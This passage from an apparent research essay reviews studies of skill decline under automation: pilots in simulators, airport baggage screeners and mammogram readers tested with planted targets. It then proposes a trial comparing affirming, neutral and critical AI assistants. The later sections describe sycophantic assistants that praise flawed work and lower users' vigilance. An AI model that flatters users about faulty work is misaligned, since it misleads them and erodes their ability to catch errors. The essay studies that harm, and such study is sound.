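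The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer, they had to use radio beacons, which all of them had trained to do but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But seven misjudged where to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made no such errors. The others generally remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were or what came next.

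Casner and colleagues interpret these errors as lost skill, but they had not tested the same pilots earlier and relied on the pilots' own reports that they had once had plenty of training. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon. A real copilot would also have caught some of the mistakes.

### Noticing a failed instrument

The test closest to error detection involved three instrument failures. The researchers secretly disabled the warnings that would normally alert the crew. They made one altimeter lag and skewed one heading indicator, while other instruments in the cockpit still showed the correct altitude and heading. They then blocked the airspeed sensors, which made every airspeed reading wrong. The table shows how the 16 pilots responded.

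| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Pilots mentioned a problem in 47 of 48 cases, so by this measure they had kept nearly all of their ability to notice errors. They had more trouble acting on what they noticed. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. In the airspeed failure, 14 pilots lowered the nose after the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem with no more than two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

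The figure of 47 out of 48 may overstate how well pilots detect failures unprompted. Casner and colleagues do not report when each pilot spoke up, and some may have spoken up only after an altitude alert or a stall warning. Pilots also expect trouble in a simulator, which would lower their criterion for calling something a fault. The study does not report false alarms, so we cannot calculate sensitivity or criterion.

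Most pilots soon realized something was wrong despite the missing warnings, probably because the instruments contradicted one another or the aircraft behaved oddly. But noticing a problem isn't enough to resolve it. If the insurance analyst notices an odd figure but has forgotten how to trace the cause, she may still let the chatbot talk her out of her doubt.

### Pilots whose thoughts drifted

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers when the autopilot was on, 12% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director and 7% when they used only the basic instruments.

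The more often pilots' thoughts drifted, the more navigation errors they made (r = 0.56) and the more stall warnings they triggered during the airspeed failure (r = 0.76). Pilots whose thoughts drifted more did not make more handling errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and had lost the skill as a result.

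This explanation is plausible, but the correlations can't establish it. With only 16 pilots, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who were tired that day might have both daydreamed and made mistakes without having lost any skill. To test the explanation, researchers could train randomly chosen pilots to follow the flight actively and see whether they kept their navigation skills better than the others. Casner and colleagues call for similar research but doubt that people can easily stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

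### Recent practice and total experience

Hand-eye skills suffer somewhat from disuse. In Ebbatson (2009), *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, an examiner judged that a significant proportion of pilots flew a demanding manual task poorly. Performance depended more on how much the pilots had flown by hand recently than on their longer-term manual experience. Recent practice especially affected how well they controlled airspeed.

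Ebbatson opens with an accident that involved both kinds of skill. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand at East Midlands airport in England but forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no command to descend. The aircraft flew through the correct descent path. The crew noticed, switched the flight director off and continued on basic instruments. They had enough distance left to recover, but the pilot let the speed fall too far and the tail struck the runway.

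In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline scheduled randomly selected pilots for the test as part of their duties, which largely avoided over-representing confident pilots, who are more likely to volunteer. In the previous 30 days, the captains had averaged 3.4 landings each and the first officers 16.6. When the autopilot failed before landing, seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits for a licence test. That difference alone could be due to chance (P = 0.07 by a standard exact test), but the captains' average error was also more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically.

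The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) separated rank from route type by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted performance best, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately, so rank probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, and the aircraft still differed. Long-haul pilots also make fewer flights, so their weaker performance may come from landing less often rather than from using more automation on each flight.

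The studies used different standards, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that handling skills were mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used a limit of one dot on the scale and also measured smaller errors. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still fly within the looser limits.

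Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reports that 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had overrated their own skills. Asking pilots whether they need practice is therefore a poor way to decide who gets it.

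### Skills measured over weeks and months

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) followed people over time, though they were students with no flying experience. The students learned to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and trained until they got every practice question right. They then returned every two weeks for five sessions. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the middle three, one group kept using it, one used an electronic version that did the calculations, and one alternated between the two.

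| Tool in the middle three sessions | People | Correct, first session | Correct, last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Electronic version | 16 | 77% | 37% |

Scores fell by 40 points in the group with the electronic version and by 20 in the group that always used the slide rule (P = 0.045). But seven of those extra 20 points reflect a gap that already existed in the first session, before the groups were treated differently. By a rough calculation, the final scores alone, 37% and 50%, do not differ significantly. Each test had only six questions, and 13 of the original 59 students dropped out.

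Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that using the electronic version weakened the skill, because the slide-rule group had three more practice sessions. A fourth group that did nothing between the first and last sessions would have shown whether using the electronic version was any worse than taking a break. The experiment suggests that watching a tool produce answers is a poor substitute for working them out. Even with practice, the slide-rule group lost most of its 20 points in the first two weeks and never regained them. The students got no feedback, so they could repeat the same mistake in every session.

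In interviews for the same project, experienced pilots identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade. Estimation helps people detect errors because it gives them something to compare with the computer's answer. A pilot who expects to burn about 10 gallons will question a result of 30, but one with no estimate may accept it. The analyst needs the same skill to notice that a growth rate is implausible before she checks which year it starts from.

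*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also found signs that estimation fades. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24. Collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots' knowledge of how the automation works also seemed to fade. The groups were small, and Lubold and colleagues conclude that time away was not the only cause. The pilots who had been away had also stopped flying altogether, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automation.

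### What the rules require and what regulators advise

US rules require pilots to have recent experience, and Casner and colleagues give the limit for flying under instrument rules as six months of inactivity. This protects against long breaks, which airline pilots rarely have. They fly often, but automation does much of the flying.

Airlines must also train their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that the agency still lists as active, sets out these requirements, which include recovering from a stall, taking off with a simulated engine failure and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Many of the pilots in the 747 simulator failed to handle the last of these.

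The circular's other recommendations are not legally binding. It encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, and to do so for a whole departure or arrival at least occasionally. It advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that their performance may not reveal their underlying skill. The FAA therefore recommends adding unexpected situations that test how pilots think as well as how they handle the aircraft.

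European guidance is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. In its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first. Its recommendations are not mandatory. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

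### Whether the practices preserve skill

| Practice | Status | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flying on ordinary flights | Recommended in the US and Europe | Pilots with more recent practice handle the aircraft better, but no random assignment |
| Set manoeuvres in a simulator | Required in the US | Some pilots with four simulator sessions a year still exceeded licence limits |
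| Unexpected failures in a simulator | Recommended in the US | Plausible, but little direct evidence from airline pilots |

The main argument for flying manually on ordinary flights is that recent practice is linked to better handling. There is less evidence of a similar link for cognitive skills, and hand flying may not exercise them. A pilot who steers by following the flight director while the computer navigates gets no practice at keeping track of the route. Casner and colleagues think this kind of practice probably doesn't even keep instrument scanning sharp.

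Recurrent simulator sessions evidently don't keep every pilot up to standard. All the pilots tested by Haslbeck and colleagues had four sessions a year, yet a quarter of the long-haul captains exceeded the limits. They might have done worse without the sessions, but the result suggests that what pilots practise matters more than how many sessions they have.

The evidence on failure training is also weak. In the 747 simulator, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three failures than the nine who did not. With groups this small, the study could have missed a useful benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have practised only a few familiar failures, which would support the FAA's advice to vary them. The spacecraft experiment, in which trainees benefited from seeing an aid miss faults, is consistent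 with that advice, but it tested students soon after training.

A stronger test would assign pilots to different kinds of practice. Talleur, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) did this to evaluate training equipment in *Personal Computer Aviation Training Devices*. They gave 106 pilots a proficiency check, then divided them equally among practice in an aircraft, in a flight training device, on a personal computer, and no practice. Airlines could compare hand-flying schedules in the same way. European airlines' policies already differ, so researchers could also compare their pilots, especially those who fly the same aircraft on similar routes.

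EASA already asks airlines to use recorded flight data to monitor how manual flying affects precision, but its 2025 bulletin reports no test of whether any particular amount of practice preserves skill. Flight data can show that a pilot drifted off course, but usually not whether the pilot detected an error, such as a faulty instrument, and worked out which reading to trust. Because the data mainly measure the skills that fade least, an airline that relied on them could wrongly conclude that its pilots' skills were intact.

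## Planted test images for airport screeners and mammogram readers

Flight data rarely show whether a pilot noticed an error, because nobody knows how many errors there were. Airport security and breast screening avoid this problem by planting test items. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In Britain, mammogram readers regularly judge sets of test cases with known answers in a scheme called PERFORMS.

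Airport screeners and mammogram readers search for something that is rarely there. A good AI assistant can put its user in the same position. In the earlier example, the candid assistant left the insurance analyst with 910 figures, of which only 10 were wrong.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching artificial X-ray images of baggage missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013).

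After further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a higher criterion, with sensitivity unchanged. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the images contained one, while sensitivity did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

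According to a leading explanation, when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they also give up searching sooner. Eye-tracking studies support the second part, because they show that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare, as the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes.

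Fleck and Mitroff (2007) proposed a simpler explanation: people get used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes press that key too fast, although they have seen the target. People in their experiment caught many of these mistakes when given a chance to correct their last answer. Such hasty answers seem to explain misses in easy searches. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that a chance to correct the answer did not remove the effect in harder searches.

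Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Constant compliments from an assistant could raise the analyst's criterion in the same way, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Bursts of frequent targets

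In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. Only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that one, people searched 1,000 bag images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interspersed ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, in which half the images contained a target. People then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same.

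Two later studies, one with professional baggage screeners and one with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts of planted targets improved sensitivity as well as lowering the criterion. Chen and Howe, who summarise these studies, add that the benefit fades within a few dozen images, so they tested a constant supply of planted targets. Young adults with no medical training searched for a letter or a blurry disc that imitated a tumour, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe compared this with double reading, in which two people check every image and a third settles disagreements. The planted targets lowered the criterion, but Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity and advised against a clinical trial.

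Training with too many targets can also lead people to expect them too often. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on bag images and then tested them with unfamiliar weapons in 20% of the bags. Students who had seen a weapon in every training image raised false alarms on 42% of the harmless bags, compared with 2% for students who had seen one in 20% of their training images.

### How threat image projection works

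Threat image projection, or TIP, plants targets in live work. For carry-on bags, it works as follows.

1. The software picks a picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other weapon from its library and merges it into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, at a random position.
2. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
3. A message tells the screener whether they caught or missed a planted item. If they raised an alarm when there was no planted item, it tells them that too.
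4. The software logs a hit or a miss. After a hit, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted item. After an alarm on a bag with no planted item, staff inspect the bag further.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically use threat image projection (TIP) on 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners get no message when they correctly clear a bag, so TIP avoids the stream of "correct, nothing there" feedback that seems to raise people's criterion for reporting a target in the laboratory. The bursts also avoided this by giving feedback only while targets were frequent.

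According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at many airports in the European Union must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

A fair score has to distinguish a weak screener from one who happened to get difficult images. Researchers test this by splitting each person's results in two and checking how well the halves agree. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that for 333 screeners of carry-on bags, the correlation between odd and even days was only 0.33, even after seven months. Most of these screeners caught nearly all the planted images, so there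 was little difference between them to measure. For 74 screeners of checked bags, who were tested with harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

Buser and colleagues analysed a much larger record, with 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners of carry-on bags over four years. About 100 items per person gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for the average hit rate to stay below 90%. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It rises with the number of items according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

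r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

where r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many items. Starting from 0.7 at 100 items, a screener needs about 170 items for 0.8 and about 390 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions about individuals such as compulsory retraining. Screeners at this airport saw about 410 items a year each if all of them stayed for the four years, so half a year of results would have a reliability of about 0.83.

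That is also enough to track one person over time. If a screener catches 85% of 205 items in half a year, chance typically moves the score by about 2.5 points. Chance could easily explain a fall of two or three points from one half-year to the next, but not a fall of seven.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at recognising planted images. To check, Buser and colleagues used nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. Screeners with higher TIP scores were more likely to catch them. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, from 2017, found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

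The scores have a more basic flaw for carry-on bags, because they count only hits. When a screener raises an alarm on a bag with no planted item, the software can't tell whether it is a false alarm or the screener has found a real knife. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners. Suppose two screeners both catch 80% of planted items, but one raises false alarms on 2% of harmless bags and the other on 15%. Their hit rates are the same, but their sensitivity differs greatly, with d′ values of 2.9 and 1.9. Screeners never see checked bags next to their owners, so for these bags the software can show whole images of harmless bags and measure false alarms properly.

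### Recognisable images and missing records

Some planted items look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After correcting for the mix of images, the researchers estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was more common when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real weapons.

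The library also affects what screeners expect to find. In a baggage game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Seeing one kind of target often doesn't necessarily help people find another kind. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, adding common tools helped participants detect a rare tool, but adding common water bottles did not help them detect a rare gun. A kind of weapon that seldom appears in the library may therefore remain easy to miss. Similarly, planting wrong base years in the analyst's drafts might not make her better at noticing an invented source.

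Even a sound test is of little use if nobody collects and analyses the results. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit agency, reported that in every year it examined, some airports had failed to send their threat image projection (TIP) results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. Officials also did not systematically analyse the results for national trends that could guide training.

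### PERFORMS

All radiologists, specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians who read mammograms for the British screening programme must take part in PERFORMS. Twice a year they judge 60 cases, which include difficult cancers as well as normal and benign cases, as Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. The normal and benign cases allow the test to measure false alarms as well as detected cancers.

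One set of 60 cases gives only a rough estimate of a reader's hit rate. Even if half of the cases showed cancer, chance would typically move a hit rate of 80% by about seven percentage points.

*Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared 447 readers' test scores with their clinical results over three years. Each score was an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Like d′, AUC does not depend on the criterion. The researchers divided readers into four groups by whether they found many or few cancers and recalled many or few women. Readers who found many cancers had higher test scores than those who found few cancers and recalled many women.

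The link between test scores and clinic results is real but weak. From the reported statistics, membership of the four groups accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. Clinic results are noisy because cancer is rare, so even an excellent test would not match them closely. An earlier regional study found a strong correlation between PERFORMS scores and cancer detection in the clinic, according to a 2018 conference abstract by Chen, Dong and colleagues.

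Readers get their results back so that they can improve. In October 2021, because needless recalls were increasing, the organisers also offered an optional set of cases chosen to help readers recognise harmless features. Among the 317 readers who completed it and took the regular tests before and after, the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. This could be because readers required stronger evidence before recalling someone, rather than because they had become better at telling cancer from harmless features.

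Some evidence links results on other test sets to readers' later work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (2024) examined 41 readers around the year they first took such a test. Readers who found a larger share of the cancers in the test later improved more at detecting real cancers (r = 0.69), while those who correctly cleared more of the normal cases improved less (r = −0.53). Readers who were quick to call a case suspicious seem to have improved most, but the correlations can't show whether the tests caused any of the improvement.

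### The same cancers, hidden and announced

Radiologists taking PERFORMS know that they are being tested and that cancers will be far more common than usual. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how much this can affect detection. Over nine months, they planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. The planted cases had invented names and raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in an announced session of about three hours.

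The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the pooled rates.

| | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in clinic work | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Announced session | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

By a rough calculation, the difference in criterion is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity could be. All six radiologists in the announced session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. So these radiologists could see most of the cancers they were missing. Wolfe warned that the 30% miss rate does not measure the hospital's performance, because the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases (WBUR, 2011).

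Besides the difference in cancer frequency, the radiologists in the announced session knew that no patient depended on their answers, so a false alarm was harmless. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic. An announced test with cancers at their usual frequency would separate the effect of frequency from the effect of knowing it was a test, but each radiologist would have to judge thousands of normal mammograms.

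A higher criterion is partly reasonable when cancer is rare. If 1% of cases show cancer, the formula given earlier puts the best c at about 3.4 for someone with a d′ of 1.37 who considers both kinds of error equally bad. That person would find fewer than one in 200 cancers. The radiologists' criterion was far lower, at 0.16, so they evidently considered a missed cancer much worse than a needless recall.

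Hidden tests measure how well people detect errors in their ordinary work, and announced tests measure how well they can do it when they try. A poor score on a hidden test could come from lost skill or low vigilance. An announced test can rule out a large loss of skill, but it is a poor measure of everyday vigilance. If the analyst found 18 of 20 planted errors on an announced test and only 10 of 20 similar ones in her weekly work, she would need help with vigilance, and retraining her to recognise errors would probably waste time. If she found 10 both times, lost skill would be a more likely explanation.

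Hidden tests can also change the work they measure. Airport screeners know they are monitored through threat image projection (TIP), but not which bags will show a planted weapon, so their scores probably reflect how vigilant they are when they know they are being watched. This effect is partly intentional, because the planted images are meant to keep screeners alert.

### Monitoring or preserving skill

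| | Threat image projection | PERFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Unpredictable, during live work | Announced, twice a year |
| Test items per person | About 410 a year at one European airport | 120 cases a year |
| False alarms | Poorly recorded for carry-on bags | Recorded |
| Link to real performance | Predicts covert test results | Weak link to clinic results |
| Evidence of preserving detection | Indirect, from laboratory bursts | One fall in recalls after special practice |

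The evidence that these schemes can monitor skill is better than the evidence that they preserve it. TIP has the stronger case for preserving detection, since it gives screeners frequent practice and feedback during the work that requires them to stay alert. But the supporting experiments mostly found that participants became more willing to report a target (a lower criterion), and only some found that they became better at telling targets from harmless items (higher sensitivity). TIP may therefore keep screeners willing to raise an alarm without doing much for their ability to recognise a weapon. The 120 cases a year in PERFORMS are probably too few to maintain a skill alone, especially for people who already read mammograms all year, though the feedback may correct particular weaknesses.

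Airports could test the benefit directly by randomly assigning screeners to see planted items in 1% or 4% of bags, both within the usual range, and comparing how many real items each group catches in covert tests. If screeners catch about 80% of those items, 1,200 covert tests would probably reveal a difference of six or seven percentage points. Airports would also need to record false alarms, or they could mistake a greater willingness to flag bags for better skill.

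## A longitudinal trial that could detect the decline

None of the studies so far gave people an affirming assistant for months and then tested how well they found errors without it. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed AI users for six months but relied on their own reports of how well they could check. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants tried four mathematics problems, and those who used ChatGPT said whether its solution was right and whether they could prove it.

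In the study by Hümmer and colleagues, belief in the solution to the hardest problem was 34.6 percentage points higher than accuracy, so people's reports are a poor guide to how well they check. Accuracy ranged from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest, but this range compares problems and doesn't show a decline over time. The study also had no comparison group, and different people answered each survey. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether people can find errors in deliberately wrong AI solutions.

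A randomised trial of people who check documents or code as part of their job could detect this decline. Nobody has run the trial proposed here, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately. Its figures are planning assumptions.

### Four groups, three with the same help

The trial recruits analysts, editors, programmers and others who review work, at most one from each team, so that colleagues in different groups don't share an assistant. Three randomly chosen groups use an affirming, neutral or critical assistant in their ordinary work for six months. A fourth group uses no AI.

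The three assistants should differ only in the verdict they give on the user's work, so one model prepares the rest of every reply without access to the user's group assignment. This model rewords the text, does any calculations and lists the errors it finds, and a second step then adds the verdict.

Suppose the insurance analyst submits a memo with an invented source and a growth rate calculated from the wrong base year, and the model detects only the invented source. All three assistants flag the source and offer the same rewording, but none mentions the base year. The affirming assistant adds that the rest of the memo is accurate and well argued. The neutral assistant adds nothing, and the critical one says that the rest may contain mistakes and needs another check.

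The verdicts can't be equally accurate, because the affirming one is wrong whenever an error remains and the critical one is needless whenever none does. Everything else in the replies can match. The total effect of an affirming assistant then splits into two parts:

affirming − no AI = (affirming − neutral) + (neutral − no AI)

The difference between the affirming and neutral groups measures the effect of affirmation, and the difference between the neutral and no-AI groups measures the effect of assistance. If the affirming group ends up catching 65% of errors, the neutral group 68% and the no-AI group 70%, affirmation accounts for three of the five percentage points lost and assistance for two. Comparing the critical and neutral groups shows whether general doubt keeps people more alert than no verdict.

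Matching the information would probably make the trial understate the harm from an ordinary sycophantic chatbot. The experiments on rule-finding and political opinions suggest that affirming assistants mislead people mainly by selecting evidence, and matching removes that selection. A larger trial could add a group whose assistant mentions only points that are true and support the user's view.

Researchers also need to confirm that the assistants behave as intended. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. They analysed the replies and asked participants how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them. A longer trial could do the same and count the errors each assistant flagged.

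### Nine tests and a weekly hour of checking

| When | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before the start | Work without AI, then take a baseline test |
| Months 1 to 5 | Use the assigned assistant or none, with an unassisted test each month |
| End of month 6 | Lose the assistant and take a test the same day |
| 2 and 8 weeks later | Take two more tests, still without AI |

Participants spend the first four weeks without AI because most people who do this work already use it, and a month off gives everyone the same recent history. It also lets people who can't manage without a chatbot leave before random assignment, when their departure can't make the groups unequal.

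Each test has 60 short passages or blocks of code, of which 20 contain one inserted error and 40 contain none. Half of the 60 come from other people's work and half from the participant's own. A week before each test, participants write a memo or a program without AI from a standard brief. Researchers correct the draft and then insert errors from a fixed list, such as a wrong base year or a loop that stops one step early. If affirmation only inflates participants' opinions of their own work, they will miss more errors than before in their own passages but not in other people's.

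The nine tests need nine forms of equal difficulty. Researchers can balance the forms by trying out the passages on people outside the trial, then rotate them so that a ninth of each group takes each form at each test.

Participants know when these tests are coming and earn money for every faulty passage they object to and every sound one they accept. Before each test, they estimate how many passages contain errors, which shows whether months of praise have made them expect fewer.

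After each decision, participants give the probability that it was right. Trattner recommends asking for a probability because a slider from "guessing" to "certain" can't show whether someone is overconfident. An analyst who gives an average of 90% and is right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. The Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², measures accuracy and calibration together. It penalises a wrong decision by 0.81 if the analyst was 90% sure and by 0.36 if she was 60% sure.

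Because people may be more careful in an announced test than at work, the trial also needs hidden errors. Every week, including the eight weeks after removal, participants spend a paid hour checking archived documents or old code, with their assistant if they have one. Researchers plant errors in a few items, about as often as errors occur in real work. Participants know this but not where the errors are. Nobody depends on the archived work, so a missed error does no harm.

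### Linking usage logs to test results

Two people with the same assistant can use it differently. The analyst might check the growth rate herself before asking for comments, or she might paste in the memo unread. A usage log can record which she does, but it doesn't by itself measure what she can do without AI.

Fan describes a "stock–formation gap" in the evidence. Data from AI companies cover millions of conversations, but mostly from people using skills they already have (the stock), and they don't show whether anyone is gaining or losing ability. Experiments on learning (formation) test ability, but on about a thousand people at most. Fan proposes linking people's conversation data to their own test results, with their consent. A classifier would code each exchange by topic and by whether the person or the AI did the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting. The same people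 would then take tests on those topics without AI, some after a delay and some with unfamiliar problems.

Fan tried two pilot analyses, and both failed. In one, a program classified 2,644 work tasks by the first verb in their descriptions. Human coders agreed well with each other (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately with the program (κ = 0.49). The other used conversations and grades from 181 students, who scored much higher on assignments done with AI available than in supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI. The proposed trial should therefore validate its classifier against human coders and use the same kind of test throughout.

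Because people choose how to use an assistant, even good logs can't show what causes a decline. Logs can help researchers identify possible causes, for example if the decline is concentrated among people who stopped checking for errors before asking the assistant.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how an assistant group would differ from its comparison group under each explanation.

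| Explanation | Hidden errors, assistant on | Announced test at removal | Announced test 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Misses more | No difference | No difference |
| Reduced effort | Misses more | Lower d′, shorter checking times | No difference |
| Higher criterion | Misses more, fewer false alarms | Higher c, same d′ | Higher c at first, then fading |
| Deskilling | Misses more | Lower d′ than before, despite normal effort | Still lower |
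| Mis-skilling | Misses more of the kinds the assistant approved | Lower d′ for those kinds only | Still lower for those kinds |
| Missed practice | Improves less | d′ no lower than before, but below the comparison group's | Gap narrows with practice |

If assistance causes the pattern, all three assistant groups should show it when compared with the no-AI group. If affirmation causes the pattern, the affirming group should show it when compared with the neutral group.

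Reduced effort is the hardest explanation to separate from deskilling, because both lower d′. Researchers could double the pay for a random half of the passages in each test. People who have been skimming should do better on the higher-paid passages, while people who have lost the skill should improve little.

Participants get practice during the eight weeks without AI, so a recovery by the last test could mean either that a habit faded or that they relearned a skill. A recovery within two weeks would suggest that a habit faded. Participants also take a test at the end of month five and get their assistant back the next day, so the trial can compare testing during the period of AI use with testing after the AI is removed. This comparison would directly test the proposed explanation for the conflict between the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies.

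These patterns are simplified, and a real group would probably show several at once. Someone who has skimmed for six months may also have lost some skill.

### The statistical model

Trattner suggests a model of correct answers that allows for differences between people and between items. A small change lets such a model estimate sensitivity and criterion separately. For each passage, it predicts whether the participant objects:

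z[P(objects)] = −c(g, t) + d′(g, t) × F + person effects + item effect

F is ½ for a faulty passage and −½ for a sound one, and z is the function used earlier to calculate d′ and c. The criterion and the sensitivity each take a separate value for each group g at each test t, which statisticians call a group-by-time interaction. The person effects allow for differences in how readily people object and how well they tell faulty passages from sound ones. The item effect allows for differences in how many objections passages attract.

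The effect of affirmation on sensitivity at time t is then

[d′(affirming, t) − d′(affirming, baseline)] − [d′(neutral, t) − d′(neutral, baseline)]

For example, if d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.40 in the affirming group and from 1.68 to 1.60 in the neutral group, affirmation has lowered it by 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20. Researchers should name one main comparison and one main test before they start, because with four groups, nine tests and several measures, some difference will almost certainly be significant by chance. The natural choice is the difference in d′ between the affirming and neutral groups on the day of removal.

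### How many people it needs

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose one group catches 70% of seeded errors and another catches 65%. The number of independent responses each group needs is

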